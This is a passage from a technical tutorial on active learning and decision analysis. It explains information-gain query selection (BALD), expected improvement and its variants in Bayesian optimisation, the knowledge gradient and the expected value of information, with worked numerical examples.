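Houlsby and colleagues applied the rule to a classifier in which the unknown is a function f with a Gaussian process belief. The probability of a positive label at x is Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the belief about f(x) is roughly normal with mean m and spread s, the information gain is approximately

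h(Φ(m/√(s² + 1))) − C/√(s² + C²) × exp(−m²/(2(s² + C²)))

where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way answer with probability p, and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. At m = 0 the label is always a toss-up, but the gain depends on the spread. It is 0 at s = 0, 0.28 bits at s = 1 and 0.67 bits at s = 3.

The same formula covers comparisons. Let f be the utility function, and suppose a person picks option u over option v with probability Φ(f(u) − f(v)), a close relative of the logistic model. The difference f(u) − f(v) also follows a Gaussian process, whose covariance for two pairs is

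k(u₁, u₂) + k(v₁, v₂) − k(u₁, v₂) − k(v₁, u₂)

where k is the covariance function of f. A comparison is then a classification problem in which the input is a pair of options. With the covariance exp(−d²/2) from earlier and no answers yet, every comparison is a toss-up. Comparing two options at a distance of 0.1 yields less than 0.005 bits, though, and comparing two distant ones yields about 0.4. The program avoids near-duplicates without a special instruction to do so.

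Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information the approximations lost on a standard cancer data set, using long simulations as the reference. The approximation in the noise term lost about 0.2% of the gain available from the best query. Treating the belief as normal lost far more, about 7.5% with an accurate fitting method and about 42% with the cruder Laplace approximation.

In Houlsby and colleagues' classification experiments, BALD needed fewer labels on average than any other method to reach 97.5% of the accuracy that labelling the whole pool would give. The next best method, which chose labels to reduce expected classification errors, needed a median of 1.4 more labels and much more computing time. BALD also beat random selection on three preference data sets, although the preferences came from numerical measurements, not from people. It sometimes did badly on the first few queries,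 when the program had fixed the smoothness of the function in advance and had little data. Houlsby and colleagues suggest choosing those first queries at random.

### Several questions at once, and information about what

Choosing the most informative query is optimal for a single step if the goal is to reduce entropy. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that it is not optimal in general over several rounds, or for a batch of queries sent together. The information in a batch is at most the sum of the individual gains, and it can be much less. For example, asking a reliable person the same question twice yields no more information than asking once, but both copies get the same high score. The ten highest-scoring queries may therefore be ten versions of one question. BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole, and in the 2025 comparison above it reached 63.1%, against 62.8% for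 BALD.

The learner must also choose which unknown to learn about. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derived three criteria, one for each of three such choices. A shop might want to learn a customer's tastes but not how often the customer makes mistakes when answering. Houlsby and colleagues handle this by averaging over the unknowns that are not of interest before computing the two entropies. A Bayesian optimiser can likewise measure information about the location of the best option.

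Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, object that information about a model's parameters may have little to do with the predictions people need. BALD ignores which inputs are likely to come up later, so it can favour ones that hardly ever occur. Their alternative, expected predictive information gain, measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty about its predictions on the inputs it is likely to receive.

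### Estimating the gain from samples and ensembles

For most models there is no neat formula, but a sample of M hypotheses from the belief is enough. Let pᵢ be the probability that hypothesis i gives to the answer "first option", and let p̄ be the average of these. The estimate is

IG ≈ h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pᵢ)

and it approaches the exact value as M grows. If five sampled hypotheses predict 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the estimated gain is 0.32 bits. If all five predict 0.5, it is zero.

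Sampling is difficult for large neural networks because a belief over all their weights is too big to handle. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat them as the sample. Ideally, their predictions match where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Ensembles tend to be small because each member has to be trained separately.

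Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a normal distribution over 200 numbers that control the whole network. They update it after each answer and can draw as many networks from it as they like. They compared this method with ensembles and three other ways of representing the belief, on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each. The ensembles had five members, and the other methods used 100 samples. The new method learned at least as fast per comparison as the others and ran about five times faster than the ensemble. It still performed best when every method used five samples, so its advantage was not due to the larger sample.

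Zhou and Biyik also tried uncertainty sampling and a rule that picks the comparison with the most variation among the sampled predictions. Information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random selection for all five methods. This is encouraging, but the simulated answers came from the same logistic model that the learners assumed.

### When the belief is wrong

A belief is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. A learner needs a well-calibrated belief to estimate information gain accurately, because it uses that belief to predict the answers. Suppose the shop that was asking about light laptops is 99% sure of the customer's taste when the evidence justifies only 60%. It will estimate the gain from its question as 0.02 bits, when the correct figure is 0.51. It will probably ask about something else and miss the answer that could have corrected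 its belief.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* examines this problem using models simple enough for exact calculation. Even in these models, when there were only a few observations, the BALD score could be far from the actual reduction in uncertainty from more data, because the model could not yet simulate future data accurately. The score was better at predicting how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters, which may be why it is still useful for choosing queries.

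Ensembles can fail badly on unfamiliar data. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the formation energy of materials, using data without fluorine compounds. The typical error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar kinds of compound and 1.091 on those with fluorine, where the error bars from a five-network ensemble were too short to reach the true values. The researchers then added fluorine compounds to the training data, starting with those on which the ensemble was least certain. Random selection did as well or better until they had added about a fifth of the pool. When they repeated the test with iron compounds, which the networks predicted well from the start, the ensemble's choices did better than random ones, but by no more than the margin of error.

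Recalibrating the ensemble did not solve the problem. One method multiplied all the uncertainties by a common factor, which left their order almost unchanged and so selected nearly the same compounds. A more flexible method could change the order, but it learned its corrections from familiar compounds, and these did not transfer reliably to unfamiliar ones. The study predicted numerical values rather than preferences, and it selected compounds by uncertainty sampling. Its result also bears on information gain, because if every measurement is equally noisy, the noise term is constant and the most uncertain measurement is also the most informative.

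Better calibration within a model cannot help if none of its hypotheses is right. MacKay warned that all three of the 1992 criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". Zhou and Biyik ran into this problem when they replaced the simulated answers with labels from a crowd of people. Their method assumes a single set of preferences, but the crowd had several, and none of the five methods predicted the labels well. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) proposes a possible remedy, a score that favours not only informative queries but also those that are typical of the cases the learner will face and those that dampen the effect of the model's errors. In its experiments with wrong models, this score beat the standard information-based choice.

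## Bayesian optimisation and expected improvement

Bayesian optimisation tries to find the best option, the one where a function is highest. This is a narrower goal than gaining information about the whole function, because rough estimates are enough in regions where the function is low. In each round, the program uses its current model of the function to score every option, then queries the option with the highest score. The formula for the score is called the acquisition function. Scores are quick to compute, so the program can compare thousands of options before running a single experiment.

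The two goals can lead to different queries. Suppose an engineer's best yield from a chemical process is 70%. Under the current belief, the expected yield is 40% at a low temperature, with a spread of 10 percentage points, and 69% at a setting close to the current best, with a spread of 3. If all measurements are equally noisy, the low temperature is the more informative query for an engineer who wants to map the process, because its spread is larger. But it has only about a 0.1% chance of beating 70%, compared with 37% for the other setting, so an engineer who wants the highest yield should try the setting close to the current best.

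### From Kushner to the Vilnius school

In 1964 Harold Kushner published a method for finding the highest point of a curve from noisy measurements. It models the curve as Brownian motion, the path of a randomly moving particle, and takes the next measurement at the point most likely to exceed the current best estimate. Kushner dismissed the fully optimal strategy, which plans all the remaining measurements together, as practically impossible to compute.

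Researchers in Vilnius took up the problem in the 1970s. Šaltenis published a formula for expected improvement in 1971 and tested it on functions of up to 32 variables. Later writers usually misattribute expected improvement to Mockus, who began publishing on the subject a year after Šaltenis and proposed a slightly different criterion, now called the knowledge gradient, which the next section covers. The two criteria coincide for the simple one-dimensional models that were common at the time. *Bayesian Optimisation*, a report by Branke, Hutter and colleagues on a seminar held in November 2025, summarises a talk by Roman Garnett, who found that the literature misattributes almost all the popular acquisition functions.

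Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) made expected improvement widely known in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*. They had in mind engineers who design products by computer simulation, where simulating a single car crash might take twenty hours.

### The formula

Let f* be the value of the incumbent, the best option found so far. The belief about the value Y of an untested option is normal, with mean m and spread s. If Y turns out higher than f*, the improvement is Y − f*. Otherwise the engineer keeps the incumbent and the improvement is zero. Expected improvement (EI) is the average:

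EI = E[max(Y − f*, 0)]

To calculate it, write Y as m + sU, where U is a standard normal variable, and let z = (m − f*)/s. The improvement is positive when U is above −z, so

EI = ∫ (m − f* + su) φ(u) du, for u from −z to ∞

where φ is the normal density. The constant part, m − f*, is multiplied by the probability that U exceeds −z, which by symmetry is Φ(z). The remaining part is s times the integral of uφ(u). Since uφ(u) is the derivative of −φ(u), this integral equals φ(−z), which is the same as φ(z). The result is

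EI = (m − f*) Φ(z) + s φ(z)

For example, if the incumbent is worth 1, option A with m = 1.1 and s = 0.1 has z = 1 and EI = 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.242 = 0.108. Option B with m = 0.8 and s = 0.6 has z = −1/3 and EI = −0.2 × 0.369 + 0.6 × 0.377 = 0.153. A is more likely to beat the incumbent (84% against 37%), but B gains more on average when it does (0.41 against 0.13). B has the higher EI because any result below the incumbent counts as zero gain, however bad it is, so B's larger possible losses don't offset its larger possible gains.

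EI increases with both the predicted mean m and the predicted standard deviation s. Its derivative is Φ(z) with respect to m and φ(z) with respect to s. It therefore balances exploitation and exploration without a tuning parameter.

Jones and colleagues illustrate this balance with a function of one variable that they want to minimise and have evaluated at five points. The predicted curve is lowest near x = 2.8, which is only a local minimum. A program that always queried the lowest predicted point would keep searching there and never find the true minimum. The prediction is least certain at x = 8.3, but always querying the most uncertain point would ignore what the earlier evaluations showed about where the function is low. EI has peaks at both places. The peak at 2.8 is slightly higher, so the program queries that point first. Afterwards there is little left to gain nearby, and the highest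 EI is at x = 8.8.

Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, explains that EI is the best rule if the next query is the last and the final choice must be an option that has already been measured. With more queries to come, EI is only an approximation, because it leaves out the value of information that would help to choose a later query.

### The 1998 algorithm

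Jones and colleagues call their method Efficient Global Optimization, or EGO. It begins with about ten evaluations per variable, spread evenly over the range of each. They used 21 evaluations for two variables, 33 for three and 65 for six.

The program then fits a Gaussian process. The correlation between the values at two points is exp(−Σ θₕ|dₕ|^pₕ), where dₕ is the distance between them along variable h. A large θₕ means small changes in variable h matter, and pₕ controls how smooth the function is. The program picks the parameter values that make the data most probable.

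Before relying on the model, the engineer checks it by leaving out each data point in turn, predicting it from the others and dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation. Nearly all the results should lie between −3 and 3. On the Goldstein–Price test function, a value of about 4 revealed a poor fit. Taking the logarithm of the function brought all the values into range. The predictions were still not very accurate, but the model now gave a realistic estimate of their uncertainty, and EI depends on that estimate as much as on the predictions.

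Finding the option with the highest EI is itself difficult because EI has many peaks separated by nearly flat areas. Jones and colleagues use branch and bound, which divides the space into boxes. Because EI rises with both the mean and the spread, the best mean and the largest spread possible in a box give an upper limit on its EI. The program discards any box whose limit is below an EI it has already found, and divides the rest further. In principle this finds the true maximum, but with six variables it was too slow, so the program kept only the 50 most promising boxes and finished with a local search.

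The algorithm stops when the highest EI is less than 1% of the incumbent's value. Otherwise it evaluates the chosen point, refits the model and continues. The results on four standard test functions were as follows:

| Function | Variables | Initial evaluations | Total when stopped | Error when stopped | Total needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 21 | 28 | 0.2% | 28 |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 21 | 32 | 0.1% | 32 |
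| Hartman 3 | 3 | 33 | 34 | 1.7% | 35 |
| Hartman 6 | 6 | 65 | 84 | 1.9% | 121 |

Most of the evaluations went into the initial design. On the Branin function, three evaluations after the initial design found all three global minima, and four more satisfied the stopping rule. Choosing a point took between a few seconds and a few minutes on a computer of the time, which is negligible compared with a twenty-hour simulation.

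The algorithm stopped too early on both Hartman functions. Jones and colleagues give two reasons. The model treats its fitted parameters as exact, so it understates the uncertainty. EI also measures only the gain from one more evaluation, which is less than the gain from continuing the search. When they required EI to be below 1% twice in a row before stopping, the errors fell to 0.5% and 0.6%. These results are encouraging, but they come from four noiseless functions with at most six variables.

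### Other acquisition functions

Four other rules are in wide use.

Probability of improvement is Φ(z), the chance that an option beats the incumbent by any amount. It tends to favour small, safe gains close to the incumbent. The usual remedy is to require a minimum improvement. In the example above, the rule switches from A to B once this margin exceeds 0.16, so the result depends on the margin someone chooses. In a 2001 survey, Jones nevertheless recommended applying this rule with many margins at once, out of concern that EI might be less robust when the model is wrong.

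The upper confidence bound is m + κs, an optimistic estimate of the option's value. A larger κ means more exploration. In the example, B wins whenever κ is above 0.6. In 2010 Srinivas and colleagues proved guarantees about cumulative regret, the total utility lost over all the queries, for a version in which κ grows slowly. Cumulative regret is the right measure if each query has consequences of its own, as when a doctor tries treatments on patients. Bull points out that limiting it is unnecessary if only the final choice matters.

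Thompson sampling draws one complete function at random from the belief and queries the point where that function is highest. It therefore picks each option with the probability that the option is best. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments. Because the choice is random, several laboratories can run the rule at the same time and will usually try different options.

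Entropy search picks the query with the highest expected information gain about the location of the best option, instead of about the whole function. This gain is the expected reduction in the location's entropy. The location rarely has a simple probability distribution, so programs have to approximate the calculation. Max-value entropy search uses information gain about the height of the maximum, which is easier to handle because it is a single number. Joint entropy search uses information gain about the location and height together.

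Suppose A, B and the incumbent are the only three options, the values of A and B are independent, and measurements are exact. The rules then compare A and B as follows:

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 0.108 | 0.153 | B |
| Probability of improvement | 84% | 37% | A |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | B |
| Thompson sampling (chance of being picked) | 59% | 31% | Usually A |
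| Entropy search (bits about which option is best) | 0.42 | 0.78 | B |

In the remaining 10% of cases, Thompson sampling picks the incumbent, whose value is already known, and wastes the query. Entropy search selects B, as EI does, but because B's value is so uncertain that measuring it gives more information about which option is best. It gives no weight to the size of the gain.

### Convergence with exact measurements

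Jones and colleagues conjectured that their algorithm, if it never stopped, would eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the search space. This property guarantees that a search finds the maximum of any continuous function. Vazquez and Bect proved a version of the conjecture in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007), assuming the covariance function is known. The result still holds if the program estimates the covariance from a first batch of data and then keeps it fixed.

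Bull showed that no strategy can guarantee that simple regret falls faster than n^(−ν/d), where n is the number of evaluations, d is the number of variables and ν measures the smoothness that the covariance function assumes. Bull also showed that EI with a fixed covariance achieves this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when ν is at most 1. For smoother functions, the proven rate is only n^(−1/d). With six variables, halving that bound takes 64 times as many evaluations.

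A grid of points planned in advance achieves the best possible worst-case rate for every finite ν, so by that measure it beats EI on smooth functions. Bull does not recommend grids, which make no use of earlier results and do badly in practice. A worst-case rate is therefore a poor guide to performance on typical functions. The comparison also suggests adding a safeguard to EI. A program that queries a random point some small fraction of the time and otherwise follows EI has nearly the best possible guarantee too.

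A more serious problem arises when the program keeps re-estimating the scale of the function from the data, as the 1998 algorithm does. Bull proved that for some smooth functions, the search then almost certainly never gets close to the optimum. The standard estimate of the variance is a sum of squares divided by n, the number of measurements. For the functions in the theorem, the sum never exceeds a fixed limit, so the estimate shrinks towards zero as n grows. The predicted spread shrinks with it everywhere, even in regions with no measurements, and EI there becomes too small for the program to query them. Bull restores convergence by leaving out the division by n.

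Bull's example of such a function has perfectly flat stretches, which have probability zero under a Gaussian process. Real functions can have flat stretches, and a good optimiser should cope with them, so the example matters even though someone who trusted the model could dismiss it. The theorem covers covariance functions of finite smoothness, so it does not directly apply to the 1998 tests, which used an infinitely smooth one.

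### Noisy measurements

If measurements contain errors, an option may have the highest reading only by luck. Suppose 20 options all have a true value of 0.9, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 readings will be about 1.09 on average. Now consider a new option with a predicted mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.1. Its expected improvement over the true value of 0.9 is 0.108, but a program that uses the highest reading as f* calculates only 0.010 and might pass over a good option.

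Jones and colleagues saw that improvement should refer to the underlying value, not the noisy reading, but left the problem open. Many programs now set f* to the highest predicted mean, which removes most of the effect of lucky readings but still treats the incumbent's value as known. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, correct the formula to account for uncertainty about the incumbent, and report better results than standard EI on noisy test functions and a neural network compression task.

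Even with a sensible incumbent, EI may distribute noisy measurements badly. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* examines the problem of confidently identifying the best of a finite list of options with few measurements. EI has a reputation for being too greedy, and in this setting it is provably far from optimal. The tutorial *Thinking inside the box* (2022) rates EI highly for exact measurements but notes that more sophisticated rules do better when measurements are noisy or the function has very many peaks.

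In *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the first convergence rates for standard EI with noisy measurements of a function drawn from the Gaussian process itself. After n measurements, the error bound falls roughly as 1/√n for a very smooth covariance function, apart from logarithmic factors, and roughly as n^(−ν/(2ν + d)) for a rougher one. With smoothness ν = 2.5 and d = 5 variables, the second rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many measurements. But the error here is the gap between the best reading and the true optimum. Noise can bring a mediocre option's reading close to the optimum, so a small error does not guarantee a good final recommendation.

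### Vanishing gradients and LogEI

Most programs today maximise EI by gradient ascent, starting from several points and repeatedly moving in the direction in which EI rises fastest. This fails where EI is flat. Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* that this happens often, largely because of how computers do arithmetic.

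With s = 1, an option whose predicted mean is 39 spreads below the incumbent has an EI of about 10⁻³³⁴, and one at 40 spreads has about 10⁻³⁵¹. Standard computer arithmetic rounds both numbers to zero, so the two options appear equally good. If all the starting points are in such a region, the search has no direction to follow and amounts to picking points at random. The problem gets worse during a run, because a better incumbent and smaller spreads both make z more negative. It is also worse when good values occupy only a small part of the space, as they often do in problems with many variables.

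Ament and colleagues' solution, LogEI, computes the logarithm of EI directly. For very negative z and s = 1, it is approximately

log EI ≈ −z²/2 − log(2π)/2 − 2 log|z|

which gives −769 and −808 for the two options above. The computer can now easily tell them apart. Taking a logarithm does not change which option has the highest EI, so in exact arithmetic LogEI and EI would make identical choices.

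On a bowl-shaped function of ten variables, EI stopped making progress after about 75 evaluations, while LogEI kept improving steadily. On two standard functions with many peaks, LogEI beat both EI and a form of max-value entropy search, and its lead grew with the number of variables. Joint entropy search did slightly better than LogEI on one of the two functions, but failed on the other and took nearly a hundred times as long to compute. On some engineering problems with constraints, LogEI found better designs than earlier studies had, with about a thousandth of the evaluations.

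Most of these comparisons started each search for the highest EI from 16 random points, so that cleverer starting points would not affect the results. A program that chooses its starting points well would suffer less from flat regions, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use. LogEI also brought no significant gain on two problems with about 100 variables, planning a rover's path and tuning a classifier. Ament and colleagues attribute the rover result to poor predictions from the model. A better search for the highest EI doesn't help when the EI itself is misleading. Still, the results cast doubt on older studies in which a new acquisition function beat EI, since some of those wins may have come from a numerical fault in the EI software.

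Software packages use the name "logEI" for two different quantities. *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) notes that SMAC3 uses it for ordinary expected improvement (EI) computed from a model of the objective function's logarithm. In BoTorch and Optuna, it means the logarithm of EI.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

LogEI has since become a common choice. *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026) describes a drug-design system that uses a batch form of it throughout, selecting several molecules at a time. A batch's score is the expected amount by which its best member will beat the incumbent. Two nearly identical molecules therefore score little higher together than either would alone, because they are likely to succeed or fail together.

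*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) confirms that the regions where EI is flat spread as the number of variables grows. *Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026) argues that EI can give too little guidance even when the model is exactly right, because once the incumbent is very good, hardly any option is likely to improve on it. It proposes a variant that also favours points where the function is likely to be level, as it is at the top of a peak. On random functions of seven to nine variables, the variant did better than EI, LogEI and EI with a required margin. The study deliberately did not compare the variant with acquisition functions from other families, such as entropy search or an upper confidence bound.

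No overall ranking of these algorithms has emerged. Branke and colleagues summarise a talk in which Carola Doerr said that researchers still had no agreed way of testing them, and that most papers used their own set-ups and rarely shared data. Mickaël Binois questioned the common practice of making test problems with many variables by taking a small problem and adding variables that have no effect. One of the 100-variable problems on which LogEI did well had only six variables that mattered. Antonio Candelieri pointed out that results also depend heavily on the random initial design. Researchers can average over many starts, but a company with one expensive process usually gets a single run, often starting from data it collected for another purpose.

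## The value of information for a decision

Expected improvement is a special case of the expected value of information (EVOI), which applies to any query and any decision. Ronald Howard set out the general theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard objected to using Shannon's measure of information outside communications, because it depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, Shannon's measure assigns the same amount of information to news of either.

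EVOI is the expected utility of the best choice after the answer, minus that of the best choice now:

EVOI(q) = Σ P(a) max EU(x | a) − max EU(x)

The sum runs over the possible answers a to query q, and each maximum is over the options x. Viappiani and Boutilier call the first term the expected posterior utility (EPU). The second term is the same for every query, so the query with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI.

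EVOI is measured in utility, so a learner can subtract the utility lost by asking and stop when no query offers a net gain. Information gain is measured in bits, so it can't be compared with that loss. When a person is risk-averse, some analysts instead define the value of an answer as the most that person should pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the expected rise in utility to compare different decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

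### Why a free answer never has negative value

Let x₀ be the best option now. It is still available after any answer a, so max EU(x | a) ≥ EU(x₀ | a). The right-hand side averages to EU(x₀) over the answers, so EVOI is at least zero.

The value of information is zero when x₀ remains a best option after every possible answer, so a query has value only if some answer would change the choice.

The proof averages over the answers using the learner's own belief, so a free answer can do harm if that belief is wrong. Suppose a shop thinks a customer has a 60% chance of wanting the lighter of two laptops, and believes that customers answer a direct question correctly 90% of the time. The right laptop has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. The shop calculates that asking will raise its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9. If the answers are actually random, the shop will switch to the heavier laptop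 half the time, and its average utility will fall to 0.5.

### Equal information, unequal value

A host has to book a fish restaurant or a steakhouse. The guest is equally likely to prefer fish or steak, and equally likely to prefer still or sparkling water. Asking about either preference yields one bit of information. If the right restaurant is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the question about food has an EVOI of 0.5. Both restaurants serve both kinds of water, so the question about water has an EVOI of zero.

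In the laptop shop, the six comparisons tied on information gain when answers were noiseless. EVOI separates them:

| Question | Information gain | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison that isolates the editor | 0.918 bits | 0.297 |
| A comparison that isolates the traveller | 0.918 bits | 0.285 |
| "Are you the balanced user?" | 0.918 bits | 0 |

After a comparison that isolates the editor, the shop recommends x1 to the editor, who values it at 1, and x4 to the other two users, who value it at 0.772 on average. The EPU is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.772 = 0.848. Without a question, the best recommendation is x3, worth 0.551, so the EVOI is 0.297. If the comparison isolates the traveller instead, the other two users get x1, worth 0.753 to them on average. The two comparisons differ in EVOI only because of the balanced user, who loses 0.008 by getting x4 instead of x3, but 0.046 by getting x1.

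No comparison singles out the balanced user, but the shop could ask directly whether the user is the balanced one. If the answer is yes, x3 is the best laptop, and if it is no, x3 is still tied for best because the shop can't tell whether the user is the editor or the traveller. The shop recommends x3 either way, so the question has no value for this decision.

The shop can also use EVOI to decide when to stop asking questions. Suppose the customer has picked x4 over x1, which leaves the traveller and the balanced user equally likely. Comparing x2 with x4 would now yield a full bit, more than the first question did. But the shop would gain only 0.008, and only if the customer is the balanced user, so the EVOI is 0.004. If the bother of answering another question would outweigh that gain, the shop should recommend x4 at once.

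Unreliable answers reduce EVOI. Without noise, comparing x1 with x4 and comparing x2 with x3 are each worth 0.297. Under the logistic response model with g = 5, the first comparison is worth 0.286 and the second only 0.052.

A similar measure exists for learners that have no starting distribution and use minimax regret. Viappiani and Boutilier judge a query by the worst-case loss that remains after its least helpful answer. In the laptop shop, isolating the editor reduces this loss from 0.5 to 0.008 and isolating the traveller to 0.046, so the ranking is the same.

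### Bidding for a contract

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. In millions of dollars, say, its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The two are independent. A bid b between 0 and 2 wins with probability (2 − b)/2 and then earns b − 0.5 on average. The expected profit is highest at b = 1.25. Howard calculated what the company would gain by learning either number, or both, before it bids:

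| What the company learns | Best bid | Expected profit | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25 | 0.281 | |
| Its own cost, c | 1 + c/2 | 0.292 | 0.010 |
| The lowest rival bid, r | Just below r, if r is above 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.281 |
| Both | Just below r, if r is above c | 0.583 | 0.302 |

The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Knowing the rival bid lets the company win whenever it wants to, at the highest price that will win. Knowing the cost only helps it adjust its bid and avoid some losses.

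These figures are for perfect information, so they are the most any real investigation could be worth. The company should not pay even the best cost accountants more than about $10,000 for an estimate.

### The knowledge gradient and expected improvement

In Bayesian optimisation, the query is a measurement and the final choice is the option with the highest predicted mean. EVOI is then the expected rise in the highest predicted mean:

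KG(q) = E[max m′(x)] − max m(x)

Here m(x) is the current predicted mean of option x, and m′(x) is its mean after the measurement. This is the knowledge gradient, which Frazier, Powell and Dayanik studied in 2008 for picking the best of a finite list of options from noisy measurements.

Expected improvement (EI) follows from two further assumptions, that measurements are exact and that the final choice must be an option the learner has already measured. Before the next measurement, the best choice is the incumbent, worth f*. After measuring a new option with value Y, the best choice is worth max(f*, Y). The gain is max(Y − f*, 0), and its average is EI. *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions* (Wang, Clark and colleagues, 2016) states the same two conditions. *The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Wu and Frazier, 2016) shows that the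 relationship also holds for batches of measurements.

The second assumption can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, the incumbent is worth 1, option A has a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 0.1, and option B has a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.6. EI is fairly close for the two options, at 0.108 for A and 0.153 for B. But a learner that may choose an untested option would already choose A, for an expected utility of 1.1. Measuring A helps only if it turns out worse than the incumbent, which is unlikely, while measuring B helps only if it turns out better than 1.1. The knowledge gradient is 0.008 for A and 0.119 for B.

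Noise reduces the value further. If the measurement error is as large as B's spread, the knowledge gradient of B falls from 0.119 to 0.060, because the learner moves its estimate only part of the way towards any surprising result.

The knowledge gradient also accounts for what a measurement reveals about other options. Suppose an engineer has a plant worth 1 and could build a new full-size plant, whose value has a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.5. The engineer can first run a pilot plant, whose results have a correlation of 0.9 with the full-size plant's value. The pilot is far too small to be profitable, so it will never beat the existing plant and its EI is practically zero. But its knowledge gradient is 0.134, because the engineer would build the full-size plant if the pilot's results were good.

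### The cost of computing EVOI

To calculate the EVOI of one query, a program must update its belief for each possible answer and then find the best option under each updated belief. With 100 options, choosing the first comparison this way requires calculating nearly a million expected utilities. If the options form a continuous range, each search for the best option is itself an optimisation problem. For choice queries, a theorem about recommendation sets makes most of this work unnecessary.

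Many programs use information gain as a substitute for EVOI. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) does so on the grounds that exact EVOI is generally intractable. One of its rules is meant to identify the person's broad type of taste, and another to refine the weights within a type. The laptop shop shows the risk, since learning whether the customer is the balanced type yields 0.918 bits but does not improve the recommendation.

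Questions are more useful for a decision when they are limited to outcomes that could occur. In *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) study experiments with several results to trade off, such as the performance measures of a vehicle design. A person compares possible sets of results, and the program uses the answers to pick the next experiments. The most successful ways of choosing comparisons used the experimental data to predict which results were achievable. Asking someone to compare two results that no design can produce gives information about their taste, but may not affect the choice of design.

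For comparisons with a Gaussian process belief, Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula for the new means. They assume that a person picks x over y when D + ε is positive, where D = u(x) − u(y) and ε is a standard normal error. If x wins, the mean of any option v changes by

φ(τ)/Φ(τ) × Cov(u(v), D)/√(Var(D) + 1), with τ = E(D)/√(Var(D) + 1)

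Suppose the values of x and y are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the comparison, the winner's mean rises to 0.46 and the loser's falls to −0.46, so if no other option has a mean above 0, the comparison is worth 0.46. With error-free answers it would be worth 0.56. The formula removes the approximation only from the step being planned. The program still has to approximate the belief after earlier comparisons, because that belief is not exactly a Gaussian process.

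### When no single answer is enough

EVOI as defined so far is only one-step optimal because it treats the next query as the last. It can therefore assign zero value to useful questions. Suppose a risky option yields 1 if two independent facts agree and 0 otherwise, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. A safe option yields 0.6. The risky option has an expected value of 0.5, and learning either fact alone doesn't change that, so the learner would still choose the safe option and each question has an EVOI of zero. If the learner finds out both facts, it takes the risky option when they agree and the safe one when they don't, for an average of 0.8, which is 0.2 more than it would get without asking.

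Howard's bidding company is a milder case. Learning both its own cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96 of a million dollars, slightly more than the sum of the values of learning the cost alone (1/96) and the bid alone (27/96).

In both examples, one answer makes the other more valuable. EVOI therefore lacks the diminishing returns that Golovin and Krause's guarantees require, and a learner that maximises it step by step can do much worse than the best plan.

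Many programs choose one question at a time, each time maximising the expected value of information (EVOI) of the next answer. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a method that always selects the question with the highest one-step EVOI and stops when the expected loss from the current recommendation is small enough. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that planning whole sequences of questions generally works better, but consider it impractical for all but trivial problems.

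### Planning several questions ahead

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, showed how to plan the whole sequence. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning when the true state of the world is hidden. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function. At each step the program either recommends an option and stops, or pays c(q) to ask query q. Leaving out a discount on later rewards, the value of a belief P is

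V(P) = max{ max EU(x), max [Σ P(a) V(P after a) − c(q)] }

where the first inner maximum is over options and the second over queries. V appears on both sides because the value of asking depends on what the program will do next. In the example with two facts, let each question cost 0.05. After one fact, asking about the other gives 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. Asking about the first fact is therefore worth 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, which is more than the 0.6 from stopping.

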